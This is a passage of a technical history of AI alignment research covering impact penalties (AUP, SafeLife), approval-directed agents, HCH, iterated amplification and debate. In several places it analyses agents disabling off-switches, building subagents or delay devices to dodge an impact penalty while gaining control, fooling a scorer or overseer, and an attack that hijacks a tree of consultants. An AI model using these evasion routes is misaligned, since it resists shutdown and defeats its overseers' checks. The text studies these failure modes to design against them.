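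- For the shortcut, the penalty is |4 − 10| + |10 − 10| = 6 and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. The scaled penalty is 6/20, or 0.3, so the shortcut is worth 1.0 − 0.3λ.
- For the detour, the penalty is 0, so it is still worth 0.9.

The shortcut scores 1.0 − 0.3λ and the detour scores 0.9, so the detour scores higher when λ exceeds 1/3. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner's experiments, the shortcut scores about 0.8.

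The auxiliary goals need not be related to what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, on the theory that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Paint spilled on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designer should have specified. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will then usually stay able to pursue the right one, so the designer can correct its goal later.

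AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more capable robot could also do more good, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown. If the robot is about to be shut down by default, disabling its off-switch makes almost every auxiliary goal more achievable. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalising the absolute value of the change can also discourage changes people would welcome.

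Delayed effects need the same treatment as before. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the robot stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, and the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although staying on is worth about 250 points more than shutting down. An inaction rollout, in which the robot keeps doing nothing until it shuts down, recovers most of the missing penalty.

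### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability, with an ordinary learner and with altered versions of AUP in five grid worlds. Each world had one side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is walking back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
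- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 point for the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points for the side effect in a separate score that the agent never saw. The agent learned the values of 30 random auxiliary goals over 6,000 episodes. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. The exceptions were the ordinary learner and "model-free AUP", which used the formula without rollouts.

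| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary learner | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
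| AUP, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures fit the theory. The starting-state version stopped the pallet, the inaction version put the vase back, and the version that counted only losses disabled the switch. In the Correction test, an agent that left the switch alone could not finish its task, so passing meant accepting shutdown and earning no reward.

The table is weaker evidence that attainable utility is a better thing to measure than reachability. The tested version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's settings. They thought AUP's practical advantage was that it needs less computation, because relative reachability compares every pair of states, whereas AUP needs only the Q-values of a few goals. Five random goals were enough in Options.

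The weight λ still had to fall within a range. In Options, the agent caused the side effect again when λ was too small. Reaching the goal ended the episode and cut every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the reward was 1 − λ. The agent therefore never finished its task when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, a procedure Armstrong and Levinstein had thought unsafe for a very capable system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) later proposed adjusting λ while the system runs.

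### Future tasks

Rollouts do not catch every delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not change that penalty. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door.

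They therefore returned to the inaction baseline and derived the penalty from a simpler idea, that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. The agent earns a bonus for how well it could carry out a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach a particular state. Breaking a vase reduces this bonus because the agent could no longer complete a task such as putting flowers in it.

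On its own, this bonus would make the agent take the sushi, since some future tasks involve sushi. To prevent this, the method adds a hypothetical reference agent that has done nothing so far, and gives the bonus only when both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the bonus for the task is γ raised to the larger of the two. With γ = 0.9 and three steps for each, the bonus for the flowers is 0.9³, or 0.729. It is zero if the agent has broken the vase. The bonus for a task that needs the sushi is zero whether or not the agent takes the sushi, because in the reference agent's world the customer has already eaten it.

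Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without chance, following the baseline maximizes this bonus for an agent with no other task. Random events make the comparison with the baseline harder. If a visitor has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should be compared with a reference world in which the visitor does the same thing, and it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulation.

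In the tests, an ordinary agent caused 2 side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, and 3 in a puzzle with three of each. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state made no difference, because collecting a coin already made a return impossible. The future-task bonus, computed exactly, reduced side effects to 0 in the smaller puzzle. The exact computation ran out of memory on the larger puzzle, where a neural-network approximation averaged about 1.04 side effects per episode.

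Returning to the inaction baseline also brought back offsetting. The paper argues that some offsetting is desirable, such as closing the door, and some is not, such as putting a rescued vase back. It proposes using the task reward to separate the two, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it. This is reasonable when the designer knows which effects belong to the task, but it means the reward function must again handle part of the side-effects problem.

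### A single goal in SafeLife

Grid worlds like these have a few dozen states and one thing the agent can break. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves through a large grid, creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

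Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward, but the side-effect score measured how far the final green pattern differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

The experiments used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to obtain that reward and, in the basic set-up, 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the AUP penalty. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

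| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

Agents trained with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, disturbed fewer green cells than AUP agents in two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, though they earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, they usually earned none. The starting-state baseline had shown the same weakness in much smaller worlds.

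These results are encouraging but unstable. In a separate trial of different settings on the first task, side effects under the same default settings were just over half of PPO's, rather than 27.8%, and results varied with the set of levels. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising λ further made the agent stop moving.

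It was also unclear why one goal was enough. Four or eight goals gave surprisingly poor results, although extra goals had helped in the grid worlds. A goal made by a purely random formula, without the trained network, cut side effects by 48% in the task with random yellow cells but did little in the other tasks. The success therefore probably depended partly on what the network had learned about SafeLife, and "random" overstates how arbitrary the goal was.

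### The subagent objection

Armstrong raised an objection that these experiments could not test. AUP counts only changes in what the agent itself can achieve. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by building a subagent that pursues the task and keeps the builder's abilities where they would have been if the builder had done nothing.

If the robot in the earlier example, with two auxiliary goals worth 10 each, builds a powerful and obedient subagent, each goal might become worth 50. The penalty is then 80, the scaled penalty is 80/20 = 4, and at λ = 0.67 the robot loses about 2.7 points, more than the task is worth. But if the subagent also restrains the robot so that each goal is again worth exactly 10, the penalty is zero, even though the subagent can still change everything else.

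One reply is that building a subagent takes time and changes the builder's abilities before any restraint takes effect, so the agent would be penalized. With the stepwise baseline, however, the penalty applies only during construction. Once the subagent exists, it is part of the world in which the agent does nothing, so its later actions count as the default. The agent also has an incentive to include the restraint from the start, which would make the penalty during construction smaller. The reply therefore shows that building a subagent incurs some penalty, but doesn't establish a minimum size for it.

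Another reply changes what AUP measures. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) shifted the emphasis from side effects to power-seeking, and came to favour penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. Building a subagent devoted to that goal makes the goal easier to achieve, so it should raise the penalty even if the auxiliary goals stay at 10.

This closes the simplest version of the loophole, but an agent can also manipulate the comparison without a subagent. Suppose a plan to seize control takes 100 steps. Normally each step brings the agent closer to control than doing nothing would, and AUP penalises the difference. Now suppose the agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it does nothing at least once along the way. At every point, doing nothing loses one step but avoids the delay, so the agent would gain control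 just as soon as if it had acted. The one-step penalty is therefore zero throughout, and the plan takes only one step longer. A rollout with several steps of inaction would detect this particular device, because the agent could act once, then do nothing, and still be one step ahead of where it would be if it had done nothing throughout.

A measure that does not refer to the agent's own abilities would avoid the original objection. The twenty billion questions are about the state of the world, regardless of who changed it, and the comparison is with a world in which neither the agent nor its subagent ever existed. But nobody knew how to compute that penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned against relying on such repairs, because people stop patching a design when they run out of objections, which may happen before it is safe.

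## HCH and iterated amplification, 2014 to 2018

Quantilizers and impact measures limit the damage from a wrong objective. Paul Christiano, later a researcher at OpenAI, instead tried to improve the judgement that the system learns from. In December 2014 he proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after long thought, rather than aiming at an outcome.

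### Acting as the overseer would approve

Christiano called the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it on a scale from 0 to 1, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would consider good, whereas a program that aims to win will play strong moves that no onlooker understands. Arthur will miss an excellent move if either of them fails to see its merit, so Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of the two is weaker.

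Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error. Approval also leaves more decisions for later. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of, which may include correcting a flaw in Arthur's own design.

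Hugh still has to use the rating scale to show how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge or take a detour. Arthur estimates a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives over the bridge. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, the detour has the higher expected rating, so Arthur takes it.

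A more serious difficulty is that a capable agent searching through enough plans may find one whose description alone would mislead Hugh into approving it. Christiano's answer was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions, but no unaided person could meet that condition once the agent was smarter than people.

In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a human overseer, Hugh, rates the actions of an AI agent, Arthur. Before rating an action, Hugh can consult another copy of Arthur, which helps him judge slightly better than he would alone. He can then oversee a slightly smarter agent, which makes a better assistant, and so on up to the limit of the available technology. But Hugh also oversees the copy he consults, with help from a further copy, so the definition of his approval contains an endless chain of overseers.

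### Humans Consulting HCH

Christiano turned this chain into a definition in January 2016. In his definition, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym.

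HCH is an ideal that nobody could build, but a trained system could aim to approximate it. Christiano considered it his best way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude with unlimited help from others who think the same way.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a non-profit that studied these methods, uses multiplication to show how the process works. Each person has 15 minutes. Asked for 351 × 5,019, the person at the top might split the question like this:

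- What is 300 × 5,019? The copy who gets this question asks another copy for 3 × 5,019, receives 15,057, adds two zeros and replies 1,505,700.
- What is 50 × 5,019? The copy asks another for 5 × 5,019, receives 25,095, adds a zero and replies 250,950.
- What is 1 × 5,019? The copy replies 5,019 without asking anyone.

The person at the top adds the three replies and answers 1,761,669. This tree has six people, and each sees only one question and the replies to any sub-questions.

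Trees for harder questions would be much larger. If every person asks ten sub-questions and the tree goes five levels below the top, the number of consultations is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

At 15 minutes each, the consultations would take about 27,800 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. Another five levels would bring the total to about 11 billion consultations.

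The definition can fail to determine an answer if the tree never ends. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, any answer satisfies the definition. A commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of the original text, pointed out that the process probably has many such solutions, some of them strange. Ought avoids endless trees by giving the person at the top a budget of consultations. Each sub-question gets part of the budget, and someone with none left has to answer alone.

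The plain tree is now usually called weak HCH. Each copy answers one question and plays no further part. In strong HCH, people can go back to a copy with follow-up questions, and can put a pointer to that copy in a message to someone else. A pointer is a label that stands for something without showing its contents. For example, if the person at the top doubts the figure for 300 × 5,019, they can ask the copy who produced it to explain the calculation, or let another person question that copy.

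Pointers can also stand for data. A person can't read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, but can receive a pointer to it, look at a small part and pass the rest on. According to Ought, people who can ask sub-questions and use pointers can together carry out any computation that a computer can. This does not show that people would find the right sub-questions, and critics soon doubted that they would.

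Large trees also give mistakes more chances to spread. If people make one mistake in every 10,000 consultations, a tree of 111,111 consultations will contain about 11 mistakes. Some will do no harm, but a wrong reply can pass all the way up if nobody above checks it, and a mistake by the person at the top spoils the answer. Ought considered letting people revise parts of the tree after an answer had gone up and inspect the record of the whole computation. It acknowledged that inspecting a very large computation in small pieces might be as hard as the original problem.

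### From a tree of people to a trained model

Iterated amplification was Christiano's way of approximating such a tree without hiring the people. It alternates between amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a model, and distillation, in which a new model learns to do the same work alone:

1. Train a model, A₀, to imitate how a person answers questions.
2. Let the person answer harder questions by putting sub-questions to many copies of A₀. The person and the copies together form the amplified system.
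3. Train a new model, A₁, to give the amplified system's answers directly.
4. Put A₁ in place of A₀ and repeat from step 2.

Suppose A₀ is about as good as a person at running someone's diary and correspondence. It works faster than the person and can run in many copies, but it has no new abilities. The person can have one copy schedule the team meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the household budget, then combine the results. These decisions should be better than those the person could make alone in the same time. A₁ learns to make them immediately, and copies of A₁ help with the next round.

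If imitation were perfect and the person always asked ten sub-questions, this procedure would reproduce the tree one level at a time. An answer from A₀ would be equivalent to one consultation. A₁ imitates a person with ten copies of A₀, so its answer would be equivalent to 11 consultations, and an answer from A₂ would be equivalent to 111. By A₅ the number would reach 111,111, although in each round the person only asks sub-questions and combines the replies.

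The starting model can be much weaker. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a version in which the model began by answering at random. At that stage the person has no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. The model learns those answers and can then help the person answer slightly harder questions. Because it learns only from the answers, the finished model doesn't have to reason through a tree and may find a quicker way to reach them.

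Distillation can also use reinforcement learning instead of imitation, with the amplified system scoring the new model's answers and the model learning to get high scores. When Christiano defined HCH, he guessed that a version built on maximising a person's ratings could probably be as capable as its underlying learning algorithm, but that a version built on predicting a person's answers probably could not. However, a model trained to maximise a score may also learn to give answers that fool the scorer, which is the problem that misleading plans posed for Hugh.

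### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presents DeepMind's Go program as evidence that this kind of loop can work. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. For each board position, it predicted which move it would eventually choose and which player would win. It used these predictions to guide 1,600 steps of tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game, and chose a move from the results. It then trained itself to predict that choice without the search. Better predictions made the next search stronger, which gave the program better moves to learn from. AlphaZero later applied the method to chess and shogi, and some later methods for training language models use a similar loop.

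| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Guesses a move | Answers a question |
| Slow process | Tree search guided by the model | A person consulting copies of the model |
| What the model learns | To predict the move chosen after search | To predict the answer given after consultation |
| Outside check | Who wins the game | None |

AlphaGo Zero has an outside check that iterated amplification lacks, and the difference is substantial. Even if both players move at random, somebody wins a game of Go, and the program can use the result to correct its estimates. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines replies. If the person and the model both drift towards confident nonsense, no final score will expose it. Christiano agreed in the comments that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely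 to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for his experiments.

The comparison also doesn't test safety. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observed that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale, with no distinction between capability and alignment. An assistant could become more capable while its aims moved away from those of the person it worked for, but Go has no equivalent of this.

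Christiano hoped that letting a roughly aligned system think for longer could make it both more capable and better aligned. He did not propose tree search as the amplification step outside games, because he thought that using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

### What has to hold in every round

The safety argument is inductive. If the overseer is trustworthy, the overseer working with trustworthy copies should be too. If training preserves this trustworthiness, the new model can help oversee the next one. A failure in any round can affect every later round, because each model helps produce the data for its successor.

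Amplification therefore has to combine well-meaning parts into a well-meaning whole, which does not happen automatically. In an exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagined well-meaning agents who each carry out a small piece of an optimisation algorithm without understanding it. Because they cannot tell whether the whole computation serves a good or bad purpose, their good intentions do not make it safe. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to state a narrower assumption that would rule out such cases.

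Distillation has to produce a model that behaves like the amplified system on every input that matters, including ones that never came up in training. Average accuracy isn't enough. A model that matches its overseer on 99,999 questions out of 100,000 could still cause a catastrophe on the one that remains. Christiano looked to three techniques to make the model robust:

- Adversarial training, in which another system searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the designers then train the model on them.
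- Verification, a mathematical proof that the model's behaviour meets some specification.
- Transparency, which means examining the inside of the network to see how it reaches its answers.

None of these techniques looked ready. Adversarial training has to uncover every dangerous kind of failure, and it is hard to know whether it has done so. Verification needs a formal specification of acceptable behaviour, so it brings back much of the difficulty of writing down an objective. A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post thought safe distillation was probably the hardest part of the approach.

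The overseer also needs access to the model's information, because without it even an overseer who reasons better than the model can miss a fault. If a model recommends a contractor on evidence that the contractor will flatter the client, an overseer who sees only a low price and good references will approve for the wrong reason. Christiano treated this as a separate research problem, called informed oversight.

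These conditions concern safety, but the method also has to make the system more capable. It assumes that at least some people are above a threshold of general ability, meaning that with enough time, memory and assistants like themselves, they could eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could. Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, judged this part of the programme less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. It was also hard to study mathematically. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* points out that a proof would have to model people as reasoners with limited computing power, and that no existing model of such reasoners showed that a scheme like HCH would work.

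### Why Christiano thought it could compete

Christiano wanted a safe method that developers would use. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) set the goal of producing aligned versions of whatever AI systems turned out to work. If the aligned version costs more or performs worse, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Society then has to solve the problem through law and politics, which becomes harder the further the aligned version falls behind.

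Iterated amplification looked promising by this standard because training produces an ordinary model that answers without a person or a tree of copies behind it. It should therefore cost about as much to run as an unsafe model of the same size.

Christiano and colleagues also argued that amplification is easier than running a human organisation. It can work even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of the model together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from them, and the next round can build on that improvement. The copies can work one after another when a task is hard to divide, and there are no office politics or competing interests to manage.

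The resources needed for training were less certain. Each round needs many calls to the model to produce one answer, and extra work to make the new model robust. In a 2017 post, Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents matching the best reinforcement learning at "perhaps as high as 50%". A far more pessimistic commenter on his AlphaGo Zero post compared how long OpenAI would need to build an AGI with the safe method and without that restriction. He gave a 10 per cent chance that the safe method would take at most five times as long, 30 per cent for at most ten times and 60 per cent for at most a hundred times. Both estimates are personal judgements, since nobody had yet built even a small system of this kind for a realistic task.

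### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether the loop could learn anything at all without correct answers to train on. They chose five computing problems and each time gave the model a set of facts and a question about them. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as the model improved. A person would normally split the questions, but the researchers used a short program, which could easily produce demonstrations of 6,000 to 24,000 decisions.

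| Task | Question | Calls to the stand-in program |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through a chain of others? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after someone repeats the same reshuffle k times? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
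| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |

The reshuffle shows how the loop works. To find where an item ends up after 13 repetitions, the stand-in program queries the model for the item's position after six. It then queries the model for where an item starting from that position would be after another six, and looks up the effect of one more reshuffle. Only the lookup is guaranteed to be correct. At first the model's answers are useless, so the program gets only two or three repetitions right, using lookups alone. Once the model has learned those, the program can handle four to seven repetitions, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

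Even calls to the stand-in were limited, because in a real application each would take up a person's time. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict how the stand-in would split questions and combine replies. Four processes ran at once:

1. The stand-in answered some questions with the main model's help, and the researchers recorded each decision.
2. The second model learned to predict those decisions.
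3. The second model took the stand-in's place and answered many more questions with the main model's help.
4. The main model learned to give those answers directly.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and was at most modestly slower. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took three to ten calls to both models. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, hundreds of times the number of calls to the stand-in. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations than these, but still thought it would usually be easier to learn how to split a task than to learn the whole task from examples.

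The loop was also reasonably stable, although the model was learning from answers it had helped produce. Accuracy fell slightly with each added level, since a correct answer depended on several correct replies from the level below. The amplified system used an average of recent versions of the model instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training steadier in early trials.

The result supports the learning method much more than the safety argument. Because a program split the questions, always correctly, the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can do so, or whether a model could learn their less orderly methods. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could score the model, but iterated amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has such answers. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out questions. They did not test whether a model would keep a person's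 values through several rounds, or whether it would fail dangerously on rare inputs.

Christiano and colleagues had also chosen the training questions so that every sub-question was reasonably common among them. In a realistic task, the designer would have to anticipate which sub-questions would come up. They sketched one such task, comparing two designs for a city's public transport. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to others about construction, maintenance and disruption, and eventually to how much weight to give costs decades from now. That last question has no answer to look up, so the model would have to learn the person's values from how they combined the replies. None of the five tasks required this.

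OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its very early stages. Using real people would have introduced complications, so OpenAI left that and more realistic problems for later experiments.

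## Can hard questions be split into easy ones? Objections and experiments, 2018 to 2022

In the 2018 experiment on iterated amplification, a short program split every question correctly. People would have to split real questions themselves, and nobody knew whether they could. A person with 15 minutes and a computer probably can't answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of. In *Factored Cognition*, a page on its main research project, the non-profit Ought asks how much a tree of assistants with the same time limit would help, and which questions would remain out of reach.

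### The hypothesis, for HCH and for debate

The factored cognition hypothesis holds that nearly all important questions can be split into easier ones. For HCH, this means that each such question has a tree of sub-questions in which each person can do their part in the time allowed, knowing only their own question and the replies to any sub-questions they ask. If everyone does their part correctly, the final answer must be correct, and the people in the tree must be able to work out this split themselves. The answer should also be about as good as one from a system trained without regard to safety. The hypothesis concerns what the tree can do, not whether it stays aligned.

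Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), needs a different version. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and training rewards the one that wins according to a human judge who could not have answered the question alone. Suppose again that each question splits into ten and the tree goes five levels below the top. HCH would consult 111,111 people, while a debate would follow a single path through the tree. One system gives its answer and ten sub-answers that support it. The other picks the sub-answer it considers wrong, and the first supports that one with ten more. After five such choices, they are arguing about one small question that the judge can settle.

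The judge therefore only has to recognise a mistake when a debater points it out, and doesn't have to know how to split the question. But whenever an answer is wrong, the opposing debater must be able to find the faulty sub-answer at every level.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a probably much larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They also ran a small test in which the judge, a program, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 per cent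 when two debaters chose them. The test is weak evidence about debates in ordinary language, because arguments can be misleadingly worded and pixels can't.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) counted both amplification and debate among the major contenders, so it mattered a good deal whether hard questions could be split into easy ones.

### Yudkowsky's objections

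Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubted that many limited thinkers could together do the work of a more capable one. He imagined copies of a person who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by the evening. He argued that no copy would have time to understand Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives, and that no everyday metaphor would explain it well enough for the next copy to use. The copies might still invent it by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program, but he thought their good intentions would give no protection in that case.

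In replies that appear alongside the objections, Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies could end up running a harmful optimiser. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such optimiser and combine them without introducing one. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into parts, and hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

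Yudkowsky also pointed out that repeating a process can't take a system beyond that process's limit. If a neural network's Go moves improve for a while as it runs longer, then stop improving, training a second network to jump ahead to the later stages saves time but won't produce better moves than the first would eventually have reached. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people, even in short sessions, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

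Another objection concerned imitation. If someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily test that the program solves the cube. Testing that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals, is much harder. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have that person's aims and no others. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in the proposal, but he thought exact imitation was harder than superior performance. For example, beating Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier than playing games that a scholar could not tell from his. A system able to imitate people that closely would already be powerful enough to be dangerous, and a looser imitation might no longer be guaranteed to have only the person's aims.

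Christiano did not expect exact imitation either. He relied on informed oversight and training methods that prevent rare, disastrous failures. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He had also become pessimistic about an earlier idea of training a million predictors to check one another, which Yudkowsky estimated would make the system a million times slower. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach useless.

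By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on most of the difficulties but not on how large they were. Yudkowsky thought the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned system unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano thought MIRI's agent foundations research would face most of the same problems.

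### A prize for criticism

That same spring, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* (2018) lists several ways it might fail. For example, some parts of human thought might be both too large to learn safely from a person and impossible to split safely. He wanted arguments showing that the natural fixes for a problem would fail too.

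Wei Dai received the largest award, $5,000, for a post about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, and the discussion around that post. Dai argued that this attitude may be hard to learn from people who each see only a small piece of a task. William Saunders received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that Christiano expected to make readers less optimistic.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security. Each person in the tree is shown very little, partly because a short message is less likely to manipulate them. But a tree that can answer general questions can probably run any computer program, which Ought had cited as an advantage. Some inputs might therefore make the whole tree run an attacker's program, even if no single message looks suspicious. Langlois compared this to a known kind of hacking in which the attacker chains together fragments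 of code already on the machine instead of adding new code. Drawing on a further point from Saunders, he noted that keeping each person's view narrow could make such an attack harder to notice.

A commenter raised a simpler problem. People sometimes work on a question for months before a solution occurs to them, and they can't say how they found it, so it is unclear how they could divide that process among assistants.

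Christiano said that the criticisms had clarified his thinking. He did not describe any of the winning entries as fatal.

### Errors that voting can and cannot remove

Even if people can find good ways to split questions, they will make mistakes. Suppose each consultation has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong. A tree of 111,111 consultations would then contain 1,111 mistakes on average, and the chance that it contains none would be 0.99¹¹¹¹¹¹, or about one in 10⁴⁸⁵.

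Voting helps a great deal. If three people answer each question from the same replies and the majority decides, the result is wrong only if at least two of them are. With p = 0.01, the chance is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

or about 0.03 per cent. Larger panels reduce it further:

| People per question | Chance of a wrong majority | Expected wrong replies in the tree | Total consultations |
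|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,111 | 111,111 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 33 | 333,333 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.1 | 555,555 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.04 | 777,777 |

With seven people answering each question, the whole tree has about a 96 per cent chance of being free of mistakes, though this takes seven times as much work. Independent mistakes are therefore not much of an obstacle.

Shared mistakes are much harder to remove, and HCH consists of copies of one person. If a mistaken belief makes every copy answer one question in 1,000 wrongly, the tree will contain about 111 wrong replies however many copies vote. Voting also doesn't help when someone asks the wrong sub-question, since the panel will then agree on a correct answer to it, or when a message would mislead anyone who read it. How much these errors matter depends on how people split questions and judge the replies, which Ought set out to observe.

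### Programming in relay

The first substantial test ran from September to November 2018. In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that require some code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and code editor to someone who had not seen the problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

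The players started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a one-line bug was still there at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. In another case, the players came within about a hundred-millionth of the correct answer. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same participant made progress when an earlier player had set out a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

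These results look poor, but the players worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Many people working alone would have needed that long. The players also had little chance to practise, and they worked one after another rather than in a tree as in HCH. Goldhaber and Evans thought that relay was probably less efficient than working alone for inexperienced players, but they had not compared the two rigorously. The project's lead later said that not much could be concluded about whether hard questions can be split into easy ones, because the problems, the teams or the software might have been at fault.

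### Judging arguments one step at a time

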